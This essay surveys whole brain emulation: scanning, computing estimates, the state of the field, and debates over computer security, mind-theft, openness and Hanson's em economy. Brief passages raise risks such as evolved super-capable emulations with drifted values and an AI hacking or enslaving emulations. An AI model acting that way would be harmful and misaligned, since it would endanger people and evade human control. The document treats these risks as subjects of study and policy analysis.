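# Security, property rights and conflict among whole brain emulations

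## What a brain emulation is and why its security matters

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Some writers call it an "upload" or an "em". Nobody has made one of a human being, and perhaps nobody ever will, but economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for about thirty years about what a society with such programs would be like. Much of that argument depends on the fact that an emulation would be data on a machine, so whoever controlled the machine could copy, run, stop or change the emulation. Computer security would therefore have to protect the emulated people themselves, as well as the bank accounts and medical records it protects now.

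### From brain to program

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is still the standard technical account. It is a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and it splits the job into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model.

The scanning methods thought most likely to be used destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and estimates how each cell and synapse behaves. The result is an enormous inventory of parts, with rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. A computer runs the emulation by repeatedly applying those rules to the whole inventory. The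 emulation also needs a body and surroundings, either simulated or provided through a robot, because people deprived of sensory input start to show mental deficits within days.

Emulating a brain requires knowing its parts and the local rules they follow, but not how the brain produces thought. This assumes that below some level of detail, the fine structure stops affecting the behaviour of the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation, and they concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it.

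A brain emulation differs from an AI that has learned to imitate someone. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there isn't one. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

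The same caution applies to the "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford University announced in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes it as an AI model that will learn from about 14,000 hours of imaging of roughly 100 people. The model may predict brain activity well, but it will not be an emulation of any particular person.

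### How much computing it would take

The roadmap's estimates of the computation needed to emulate a human brain at natural speed range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ arithmetic operations per second. Nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much biological detail the emulation must include.

| What the model keeps track of | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
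| Each neuron's firing and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ |
| Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10²² |
| Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

Each figure is the product of three guesses: how many quantities the computer must track, how many operations each update takes, and how many updates each quantity needs per second. In the row for metabolites, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain's cells into 10¹⁶ tiny compartments with about 100 substances in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities. At a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates per second, the total is 10²⁵ operations per second.

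In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants chose a level of detail between individual firing neurons and metabolites, which would require 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-million-fold range. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes, which would require 10²⁷ operations or more.

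According to the roadmap, how much warning society gets before human emulation also depends on which technology matures last, and this matters for any race to be first. If computing power matures last, researchers will emulate larger and larger animals on larger and larger machines, and everyone will see human emulation coming. If scanning or brain modelling matures last, the computers will already be there, and a fairly small project could move from simple animals to people before society has thought much about it.

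### Where the technology stands

As of late 2026, a human emulation is not close. No one has a map of a human brain that shows its individual synapses. The largest piece anyone has imaged in enough detail, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the original release included only 104 that experts had fully checked. Images of an entire human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The world's total digital storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes.

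Researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, but these are feasibility tests. The "Digital Twin Brain", an earlier project unrelated to Stanford's, simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its designers inferred the connections from brain scans that show regions a few millimetres across, so the wiring between neurons was not a copy of any real person's. Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw computing speed does, and that the lack of data limits them more than any of these.

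For small animals, scientists have complete wiring maps of a nematode worm and of the fruit fly's brain. The cost of tracing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system, which The Transmitter covered in *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

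The best-known demonstration so far also uses the fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a brain model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals from the virtual body to the model's sensory neurons, computes the brain's response and converts the activity of a few output neurons into movement. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on its antennae, then walks on and eats.

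The company itself says that learning and plasticity (the way synapses change with experience) are "largely missing". So are hunger, hormones and most of what makes a real fly respond differently on different occasions. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand, and the routines that move the legs had been trained to imitate how real flies walk.

That last point drew criticism. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports the result along with the reply of Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who accepted that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". If a worm's wiring can walk a fly's body, then walking is very weak evidence that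 the brain model is right. Shiu's earlier model, which had no body, provides better evidence because it recovered parts of the feeding and grooming circuits from the wiring map and a very simple model of a neuron. But a human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human emulation that could not form memories would be of little use to itself or to an employer.

Expert opinion gives no date for the arrival of human emulations. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave an 88% chance that a brain simulation could in principle be a digital mind, but only a 15% chance that the first digital mind would be one, compared with 50% for a machine-learning system. The median estimates for the existence of digital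 minds of any kind were 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100, but the survey did not ask for a separate forecast for emulations. In written comments, respondents placed emulations in the distant future, or after the arrival of AI that matches people at almost all paid work, or possibly never. One consideration on the other side was that AI itself could speed up the research. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who find digital minds plausible or important.

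### Four things that software allows

The disputes about security depend on four properties that an emulation would have and a person in a body does not. Suppose Ines, a structural engineer, now exists as an emulation on a company's computer. The company is her host, meaning whoever controls the machine she runs on.

Someone could copy Ines. Her whole condition at a given moment is a set of stored numbers, called a saved state, and a computer that can start it once can start it again. If a thief copied the saved state, the copy would wake with Ines's memories, skills and passwords, and Ines would notice nothing because nothing would be missing. Copying or running an emulation without its permission is mind-theft. The size of the saved state would give Ines a little protection against a thief copying it over a network, but a thief inside the building could take the disks. Sandberg and Bostrom's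 storage estimates run from 8,000 to a million terabytes at the levels of detail that the Oxford workshop favoured, and even the smaller figure would take about 74 days to send, uncompressed, over a connection of ten gigabits per second.

Copies could also run in parallel. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (jefftk 2013), a short essay that credits most of its ideas to a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman, points out that this offers much more than a backup. One could save a person at her most creative and run a copy from that state for an hour on each of many problems. One could assure half the copies that some assumption is true and the other half that it is false, so that none of them wastes effort on doubt. Two hundred copies of Ines could check two hundred parts of a bridge design in an afternoon. Each would remember Ines's life before the copying and have the same grounds for thinking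 that Ines's savings are hers.

How fast Ines runs would depend on the hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than a brain if computing power is scarce. With enough of it they could run faster, and at a hundred times natural speed, a week in which her lawyer prepares an appeal would last Ines almost two years. Speed also limits how widely an emulation can be spread out. Signals take about a millisecond to cross a brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so an emulation running at natural speed can spread over about that distance before it has delays that a brain does not. At a hundred times that speed, the limit is three kilometres. A fast emulation therefore has to run more or less in one place, where one host or one government can reach all of it.

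Less is known about editing than about the other properties. The roadmap covers little beyond feeding signals or simulated drugs directly into the emulated brain, though that would be enough for a host to give Ines a simulated sedative before showing her a contract. To remove one memory or implant one loyalty, an editor would have to know where in the model to look, and it is possible to build an emulation without knowing that. Saved states would make it easier to learn, because an editor could change something, watch what happens, discard the result and start again from the same Ines, who would remember none of it.

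Software has to manage all this, and anyone with full control of that software has full control of Ines. Sandberg and Bostrom call it the "exoself", a name they borrow from the novelist Greg Egan. It would share out computing resources, collect diagnostic information and provide security, such as backups, firewalls, error detection and encryption.

### What security is supposed to achieve

The case for taking computer security seriously in emulation rests on the assumption that emulations matter morally, or at least would act as persons do. Given that, its supporters make three claims, and the people who have thought hardest about emulation disagree about all three. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg have argued that the danger of the technology would depend largely on how secure computers are. The economist Robin Hanson puts more emphasis on property, contracts and law, which require that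 owners can control their computers.

One claim is that security protects emulations themselves. If outsiders cannot break into the machine that runs Ines, they cannot steal her, alter her or put copies of her to work. It is harder to say how far security would also protect her from her host, since the host already has access to the machine.

Another argument for security is that it reduces first-mover advantage, the lasting wealth or power gained by whoever has working emulations before rivals do. A group with thousands of fast, tireless copies of its best programmers could break into everyone else's computers if they were poorly secured, and could turn a lead of months into permanent control. If those computers were secure, the group would still have a productive workforce but would be much less able to use it as a weapon.

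The third claim is that security makes rights enforceable. A law against copying, pausing or editing Ines without her consent protects her only if somebody can find out what is running on the host's machines and make the host stop.

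## The view that computer security decides how dangerous emulation is

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether emulation has any predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether any policy could make it safer. Eckersley was a computer scientist who worked on internet security, and Sandberg had co-written the Oxford roadmap. They think the danger would depend on the order in which the necessary technologies mature, and that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, on slower processors. They also think the risks seem "strongly connected" to the balance of power between computer attackers and defenders. If they are right, the security that protects Ines from thieves would also help keep the peace between countries.

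### Why anyone would steal computing power

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger from emulation depends on property rights in CPU cycles. A CPU cycle is one tick of a processor's clock, and having a property right in cycles means being able to decide what runs on a machine and keep everyone else off it. They conclude that emulation is comparatively safe if such rights are "essentially enforceable", but that its arrival is more likely to destabilise world politics if cycles are easy to steal.

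Cycles matter this much because an emulation needs them for everything. Ines needs processor time to be awake, her company needs it to get work out of her, and an army of emulations would need it to fight. A country that wants more human workers or soldiers has to wait about twenty years for them to grow up, but it could add an emulation as soon as it had a saved state and a free machine. If each emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, a data centre capable of 10²¹ could run a thousand people at natural speed. Whoever took over that data centre would gain a thousand workers or hackers.

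The size of a saved state might not slow a thief down for long. A transfer that takes 74 days at ten gigabits per second takes about eighteen hours at one terabit per second, and the thief needs only one transfer because he can make further copies locally. Small machines would be much less useful to him, because an emulation cannot run well on a million scattered phones. The property rights that matter most are therefore those in large data centres, including those that belong to banks and film studios and have never run an emulation.

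The danger of theft depends on how fast it compounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group owns enough computers to run 1,000 emulated hackers, and that every hundred hackers seize enough computing power each week to run ten more. The group grows by 10% a week and has about 142,000 hackers after a year. A rival that also starts with 1,000 emulations, but buys new computers out of profits of 10% a year, has 1,100 by then.

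Now suppose that the owners recover a fifth of the stolen capacity every week. The hackers still steal at the same rate, but the group levels off at about 2,000, because at that size its weekly gains equal its weekly losses. Theft continues, but nobody can take over the world by it, so it is fair to call property rights "essentially enforceable" in this second case. A government that wants a million more emulations has to order the chips and build the power stations, which takes years and which its rivals can see.

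### The Attacker Always Wins

Eckersley and Sandberg explore several scenarios, including one whose title, "The Attacker Always Wins", describes the worst case for security. A reader singled out this scenario as "intriguing and disturbing" in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the shared science-fiction world Orion's Arm.

A government can estimate a rival's strength by counting its data centres when computing power is safe from seizure, but the count means very little if attackers always win, because any data centre, including the government's own, could be running someone else's emulated soldiers by the next day. A country could lose most of its workforce and defences overnight, without a physical invasion.

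Fear would then cause some of the damage. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, sets out the standard argument about conventional armies. When attackers have the advantage, even a state that doesn't want its neighbour's territory has more reason to fear the neighbour's army, and may strike first. Anything it does to protect itself looks like preparation for an attack, so the neighbour arms too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

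Emulation would probably make the dilemma worse. A government that made ten thousand copies of its best security engineer to protect its networks would also have ten thousand people who knew how to break into other networks, and rivals could not be sure whether they were defending or attacking. Speed would add to the problem. If both sides' emulations ran at a hundred times natural speed, they would have a hundred subjective days to act on an incident while a cabinet spent one day discussing it. Ministers might well leave such matters to their own emulations. They could still call a halt, but they would have less time to think than the emulations did.

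However, Trager sets out the standard argument in order to challenge it, and there is a particular reason to doubt it here. If attackers always win, anything one group steals can be stolen from it in turn, so hackers need good security as much as anyone does. The scenario could therefore end in endless raiding, with no group able to keep what it takes. It ends in conquest only if a thief can lock up or disconnect the stolen machines before the next thief arrives, and in that case attackers no longer always win.

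Endless raiding might be better for governments than conquest by one side, but it would be no better for Ines. A thief who wants the processors has no use for the engineer running on them and can delete her without damaging the hardware. Each time the machine changed hands, she would depend on the new holder's goodwill.

### When to publish and when to be wary

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on security. They think openness would make the technology safer if owners can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". By openness they mean doing the science in public and releasing the software as free and open source code, which anyone may read, run and change. A project could publish the program that runs Ines without publishing Ines's saved state or anyone else's.

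A newcomer who wants to run emulations needs the know-how, a scanned brain and a very large computer. Publication gives him the know-how. If computers are secure, he still has to pay for the computer and find someone willing to be scanned. Openness then mostly means that more groups reach emulation at about the same time, that outsiders can check the code for faults, and that nobody keeps a long secret lead. If computers are insecure, he can hijack a computer and steal a scan, which is only data, so publication removes his last obstacle.

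This advice has a gap, because its condition on openness mentions only the computers that run emulations. A project could meet the condition by securing its own machines very well, and then publish its software. Thieves could then run that software in a poorly secured data centre on another continent. Openness is safe only if property rights hold in every data centre big enough to be worth stealing, which is much harder to achieve.

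Eckersley and Sandberg lean very cautiously towards the view that security is achievable. They point to "some arguments" that it "may be true", and say these tentatively imply a policy of open science and open code. Evidence from real attacks and defences since they wrote in 2013 is directly relevant to this view.

A tentative lean is a weak basis for this policy, because nobody can take back published code. A project that keeps its methods secret can still publish later if computers turn out to be secure. It will have lost some years of outside checking and perhaps frightened its rivals into a race, which are real drawbacks. But if it publishes and computers turn out to be hopelessly insecure, it has no remedy. The sensible course seems to be to publish in stages and hold back the last pieces until people with no stake in the answer have tried hard to break into the machines. Permanent secrecy,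 however, could leave one group as the only owner of emulations, with nobody outside able to check what it was doing to them.

### Would a monopoly be safer?

The case for a monopoly starts from the fact that computer security does not restrict what owners do on their own machines. Someone with a lawful copy of an emulation and his own computer could try to make the emulation more intelligent without understanding how brains work. He could use an evolutionary algorithm, which means making many copies, altering each at random, testing them, keeping the best few and repeating. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so he would create and delete many damaged people.

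The survivors would do better and better on the tests. But the tests measure ability, and nothing in the procedure preserves values. After enough rounds, the winner could be far cleverer than Ines and care about nothing she cares about. Such a mind, running at high speed and able to copy itself, would endanger everyone, even if its maker had obtained his computer honestly.

A more careful experimenter could leave long gaps between rounds, so that each improved generation had time to work out how to limit the drift in values before the next one. Or he could stop early, with people only slightly cleverer than anyone alive today, and ask them to find a safer method. Both precautions take time. If a hundred groups have the technology, all of them must accept the delay, and any group that refuses gets ahead. A monopolist could delay without being overtaken, and a strict regulator could make every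 group wait.

Who gets scanned also matters. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would be unusually willing to take risks. Those who went on to experiment on themselves would be people who were not horrified by making thousands of broken copies of themselves. Neither group seems likely to be cautious, whereas a monopolist could choose people who are.

This objection would hold even if every computer were secure. Good security would make the careless experimenter harder to stop, since it would keep out inspectors as well as thieves.

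One reply is that the experiment would be slow for those inside it. Testing whether an altered copy is better at hard problems means letting it work on them, which takes time. If each round needs a year of the copy's own time, fifty rounds take fifty years of its own time. At a hundred times natural speed, that is six months by the calendar. This gives a parliament very little time to respond, but unmodified emulations running at the same speed would have fifty years to notice and object. The reply holds only if they can see into the experimenter's computer and nobody invents a quick test of a mind's ability.

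Another reply is that technicians could scan the brains of people who had arranged to be frozen after death. Nobody would then have to give up years of life to become an early emulation, and daredevils would have less of a head start. That might well help with the problem of who volunteers, but it would do nothing about the race between groups.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether accidents or malice are the greater danger. People who fear a careless experiment want few groups to have the technology, while those who fear a ruthless government or company want many groups to have it, because anyone with a monopoly on emulation already has the sort of power they fear. Strictly regulating several licensed owners is a compromise that would avoid a monopoly, but the regulator would need some way to inspect machines built to keep outsiders out.

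A monopoly also needs good security. Its software and saved states are files, and if attackers can always break in, they will get them. So a monopoly would be hardest to keep in the world where Eckersley and Sandberg are wary of openness. It could last for a while if the project kept its machines off every outside network and its saved states were too large to steal easily. But an employee could still leave with the software on a disk, or with knowledge of the method. In a world of secure computers, a monopoly might last indefinitely, and its supporters would have to explain why a careless experiment is a greater risk than a permanent ruler.

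### Would the research help AI first?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more radically that nobody should do the research, openly or in secret. The post objects little to finished emulations, because a true emulation of a decent person would have more or less human values and might help humanity survive the arrival of more dangerous kinds of AI.

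*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites Nick Bostrom's reasons for thinking that emulation is a safer route to human-level AI. People have long experience of reasoning about other people, and an emulation should inherit human motives, although these include aggression and the desire for power. The paper also mentions a workshop that rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

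The forum post argues that long before anyone emulates a whole person, researchers will have what its author calls partial brain emulations. These reproduce some part of what makes human brains powerful, but need not talk or think. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. AI developers could combine such a partial emulation with their own training methods to get a more capable system with practically no human values. The author thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would do harm, that solving nearly all of them would do a great deal of good, and that any given research programme is much more likely to stop in the harmful range.

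The pieces would come first because some regions of the brain are easier to reach than others, and some features are much harder to measure. Electrical signals take milliseconds, but the changes in gene activity and cell shape that learning depends on take minutes, hours or days. Researchers who cannot measure something will be tempted to use machine learning to adjust the unknown parts until the whole performs well.

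The author imagines that the resulting emulation would be just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else, because it doesn't learn the way humans do. Training a program to be useful is much easier than training it to be Ines, so each gap filled this way would improve the emulation's abilities faster than its likeness to her.

The author considers several ways to avoid the problem and finds none convincing. A single secret project could try to finish the work without leaks, but this seems implausible because the work is so large and would take so many years. Researchers could copy brains blindly and try to learn nothing general from them, but a method that copies a whole brain will also copy a small piece of cortex. They could also model only the fast electrical signals and leave out the slow changes behind learning, but that emulation would form no new long-term memories,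 and the author guesses that it would be about as useful as existing language models.

If this is right, Eckersley and Sandberg's advice has a fault that computer security cannot fix, because AI developers could read the published code without stealing anything. The objection also counts against a weaker suggestion of theirs, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. Some AI developers would like to have detailed scans. The post mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has said that its data collection is meant to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

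Some readers of the post think the harm would be slight because AI companies are advancing rapidly without help from brain research. They argue that if governments ban AI research, nobody may use the pieces, and if they don't, the companies will get there anyway. The author answers that a ban would be hard to maintain and that brain research would help weaken it. There is also a tension in the readers' reply, because if an emulation could do something decisive that existing AI cannot, emulation researchers would be the first to put that ability into a computer.

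A better reply, at least on openness, distinguishes maps of the brain's wiring from models of how neurons change. Neuroscientists have studied the cerebral cortex, where much of the learning happens, for decades. A wiring map is a snapshot, so it records what an animal has learned better than how it learns. A complete map would therefore give AI developers little information about the cortex beyond what is in the tens of thousands of papers already published. Neuroscientists would learn much more from it about the deeper structures behind innate drives such as compassion, which might help people build AI with better motives. The post's author believes this argument only "a little bit", and only for wiring maps. If it is true, a project could publish its maps while holding back its models.

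Other readers doubt that detailed copying teaches much. Engineers can inspect every number inside a large language model but still have no general theory of how it thinks. The author replies that AI developers don't need a theory. They could take an emulated piece of mouse cortex, enlarge it, train it and find out what it could do.

The historical record can't settle this. The author concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far yet. That may be so, but the argument then rests on a forecast. The author also admits to having formed these opinions recently, not being an expert in neuroscience, and not having looked very hard for a plan that would avoid the problem. Participants in an earlier workshop on AI, in 2011, were just as unsure. They gave an 85% chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before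 emulation, but leaned only very narrowly towards the view that speeding up emulation would increase the risk from AI.

When emulation arrives may matter more than any of these replies. One expert in Caviola and Saad's survey supported the view that it is far off by citing the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that ended in 2023, part of which fell short of its ambitious goals. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, another forum post, goes further and argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. By its rough calculation, investing $100 million in emulation before AI reaches human level is probably not worth the money. Nearly all the benefit in that calculation comes from a narrow case in which emulations greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe and a worldwide halt to AI development gives them time to mature.

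If emulation is that far behind, research on it is less likely to help make AI safe. It is also less likely to speed AI up, although partial results would still arrive before a complete emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg's question about security would remain. As a participant in the Orion's Arm discussion pointed out, a highly competent AI would probably find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulation. The first emulated people might then have to rely on computers that AI systems had already been attacking and defending for years.

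## The view that property, contracts and law would be enough

Robin Hanson of George Mason University agrees that thieves would endanger emulations, but he forecasts that most emulations would worry more about paying rent on the computers they run on. He expects familiar institutions such as property, contracts and courts to keep the peace among emulations. He thinks the same institutions could protect humans, who would be too slow and expensive to compete with emulations for jobs.

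### Why copying drives wages down

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer who hears from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. If she is indifferent to having more people like herself around, she will agree as long as the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, she may agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its own hardware.

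Each copy can accept the same offer, so the number of lawyers grows and the price of legal work falls to the lowest wage that any of these lawyers would accept for a copy. This would happen even if most lawyers refused to make copies, provided there were too many willing ones for them to agree to hold wages up. There would be more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman, but many other lawyers would lose their jobs.

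In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that the wage for a job falls to the rent on the hardware, plus the cost of training one emulation divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good candidates to compete. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) estimates that nearly all wages will be within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time companies have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds.

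These workers would be poor but not hungry, cold or ill. They would spend most of their waking hours in virtual offices, which could be comfortable. Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. An emulation that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per hour of work as a copy that ends after eight hours of work. Hanson expects emulations to think of such an ending as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death.

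An emulation that cannot pay for hardware stops running. In 1994 Hanson wrote of copies that run out of money and have to be "evicted" from their brains. An emulation short of money could instead retire at a slower speed, since its running cost is roughly proportional to its speed. If Ines costs $10 a year at natural speed, she costs one cent a year at a thousandth of it, and experiences less than nine hours in that year. Each hour she experiences costs the same as before, but her savings have more time to grow between them. Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, and if her savings grew at that rate, she could live on the interest for a very long time. Her life would then depend entirely on the bank still owing her the money and the host still being obliged to run her.

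Hanson told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that he assumes light regulation, strong competition and minds that are hard to modify, and that he describes a settled emulation society rather than the transition to one. He simplifies in these ways to make the analysis possible, and he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

One of Hanson's assumptions already looks wrong. He expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, partly because veteran researchers had told him that their fields had come only 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years. AI has since advanced much faster. If it can do Ines's job for less than the cost of her hardware, she cannot earn enough to pay for that hardware, even if she accepts a lower wage. She would need savings or charity, and enforceable property rights would matter to her even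 more than they do in his forecast.

### What emulations would fear from thieves

Hanson names four reasons to fear mind-theft: torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. A thief with a copy of Ines could hurt her, make her design bridges without pay, or question her until she revealed her employer's plans. He could also sell her skills so cheaply that whoever paid for her training never got the money back. In his 1994 essay, Hanson describes a person who loses one copy to pirates and ends up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves in various hidden corners". He told io9 that even a believable threat to steal and torture a copy could give someone great power.

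Hanson is fairly optimistic about preventing mind-theft and writes that many strategies are available. In his 1994 essay, cautious emulations prefer to live in physical bodies, with "skulls" that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in or if the owner gives the command. They are also wary of travelling as data without strong cryptography. A few emulations would instead become "open source", free for anyone to copy and put to work. Hanson also expects mind-theft to provoke great moral outrage and charities to campaign against it.

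Ines needs a backup in case the skull destroys her, but the backup is another saved state that thieves could steal. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves every five minutes of their own time. That would make 288 saved states a day, and a thief needs only one. Encrypting the archives would help a great deal, since a key is much easier to guard than a warehouse of disks. But the skull and the key protect Ines from her host only if she controls them.

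Hanson treats "more difficult computer security" as a variation on his main scenario, so the main scenario presumably has security good enough for most owners to keep control of their machines, though he does not claim that computers will be impossible to break into.

### How law could become easier

Hanson thinks that if machines are reasonably secure, courts and police could do some things better than they can now. If an emulation named Ines is accused of approving a bridge she knew was unsafe, the court could run a copy of her saved just before she signed and ask what she knew. In *Rules*, his book's chapter on law, Hanson adds that courts could ask archived or retired emulations about their wishes, and could ask close copies of emulations that no longer exist. Even a shallow ability to read minds would help detect pain, intent and lies.

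Tiny physical tags, surveillance and the computers' operating systems would protect property by recording who owns each item and who has used it. Emulations would also agree to spend some time in simulations they could not tell from reality, so an employee who found an unguarded saved state might suspect a test and leave it alone.

The usual objection to so much surveillance is that the police learn everyone's secrets. Hanson's answer is for an officer to make a short-lived copy of herself, which is placed in an isolated computer with Ines's private files and can read whatever it likes. If the copy finds a crime, it reports it. Otherwise it ends without revealing what it read, so the outside world learns only that it found no crime.

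This might well protect Ines better than an ordinary search, after which the officer still remembers what she saw. But it would also be cheap. If hardware costs $10 a year, an hour of a police copy's time costs about a tenth of a cent, and a government could spend an hour on each of a million people for around $1,100. Whether that is good depends on what the government counts as a crime. Hanson himself expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations, partly because a ruler could put his own short-lived copies in positions of trust.

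A device that Hanson calls a "safe" uses the same idea to settle disagreements. Suppose Ines has found a weakness in a bridge, but her contract forbids her to reveal the design. Omar, who runs the city's roads, won't close the bridge just because she tells him to. Each of them makes a copy of themselves, and the copies go into a sealed computer that can send out only one bit. Inside, Ines's copy shows Omar's copy everything. Omar's copy sends out a one if he thinks the bridge should close and a zero if he doesn't, and the computer then erases both copies.

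Omar has learned nothing about the design except what the answer implies, but he now has the opinion of someone who shares his experience, interests and suspicions and has seen the evidence. In Hanson's words, Ines has shown him that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know". A ruler with military secrets could use a safe to reassure citizens in the same way.

A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but twenty can pick out one possibility from about a million, so someone would have to limit how often Omar could ask. Ines's copy could also show Omar's copy forged documents, which it could not leave the safe to check. The most serious problem is that Ines and Omar must both trust the computer, because its owner might be able to watch and learn the secret, or change the answer and make it worthless. The police search has the same weakness, so neither method can make up for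 insecure computers.

Hanson also sees a political danger in clans, each made up of all the emulations copied from one original human. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Members of a clan would trust one another more than family members do, and could form coalitions that bend the law in their favour. He concludes that keeping court decisions out of politics would take more effort than it does now. He adds that a competitive society with weak enforcement rewards successful cheats as well as those who succeed honestly.

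### When low wages make slavery unprofitable

Police copies can search only the computers the police know about. A thief could run enslaved copies of Ines on a hidden machine, and Hanson admits that finding it might require continually inspecting every object large enough to hold a computer. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, doubted that even this would work, since an inspector might not be able to tell what an encrypted program was doing. Hanson would therefore rather remove the thief's motive.

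In the blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson borrows the economist Paul Krugman's argument that enslaving a man is profitable only if a free man's wage is well above the cost of his food, housing and clothes. By 1300 Europe was crowded and poor, and serfdom had withered away. In sixteenth-century Russia, gunpowder opened the steppe to settlement, labour became scarce, and the ruling class tied peasants to the land to avoid paying them more. Hanson sees a similar temptation to enslave emulations if one costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100. He warns that minimum wages and limits on copying would strengthen that temptation, and recommends letting wages fall.

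Suppose an enslaved copy does 80% as much work as a free one, hiding and guarding it costs $5 a year, and a free worker's wage equals the value of her work. The $10 and $100 figures are Hanson's, and the others are invented.

| Free worker's yearly wage | Value of the enslaved copy's work | Hardware and guarding | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 | $15 | $65 |
| $40 | $32 | $15 | $17 |
| $18.75 | $15 | $15 | $0 |
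| $12 | $9.60 | $15 | −$5.40 |

Hanson is right about the $12 worker. But he predicts wages of up to about four times the cost of hardware, and at a wage of $40 the slave owner more than doubles his money. The argument also assumes that the owner pays for his computer. If he steals computing power, as in the scenario that worries Eckersley and Sandberg, his only cost is the $5, and even the $12 worker brings him $4.60. So low wages protect well against slavery only if they are very close to the cost of hardware and property rights in computing power already hold.

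Stolen training is a harder case. Suppose Ines's clan spends $2 million on training her for a new kind of work and hires out 100,000 copies for a year. Each copy must earn $20 to cover the training and $10 to cover the hardware, so competition cannot push the wage below $30 for long. At that wage, the clan only breaks even. A thief who copies Ines after the training gets it free. With the same 80% output and $15 in costs, he makes $9 on each copy, or $900,000 on 100,000 copies. He can also undercut the clan, which then loses its investment. Slavery is therefore profitable here even when free competition has pushed wages as low as it can.

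The wage hardly matters to a thief who wants secrets. Running Ines for a day costs less than three cents, and if she knows how to get into a bank, a day may be all the thief needs. A cruel person doesn't need her to earn anything either, and at these prices could make an emulation suffer for a year for $10. Cheaper computers would lower the price further. The low-wage argument therefore only partly addresses one of the four harms Hanson lists. For the other three, he has to rely on skulls, cryptography, police and public outrage.

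Fear might also make people work harder. Another reader of the blog argued that if torture increases output, emulations who volunteer for it will outcompete those who refuse, even without slavery. In the example above, an enslaved copy whose fear made it 60% more productive than a free worker would earn its owner a profit of $4.20 at a wage of $12. Hanson's case against widespread slavery therefore depends heavily on his belief that coercion usually doesn't get good work out of people.

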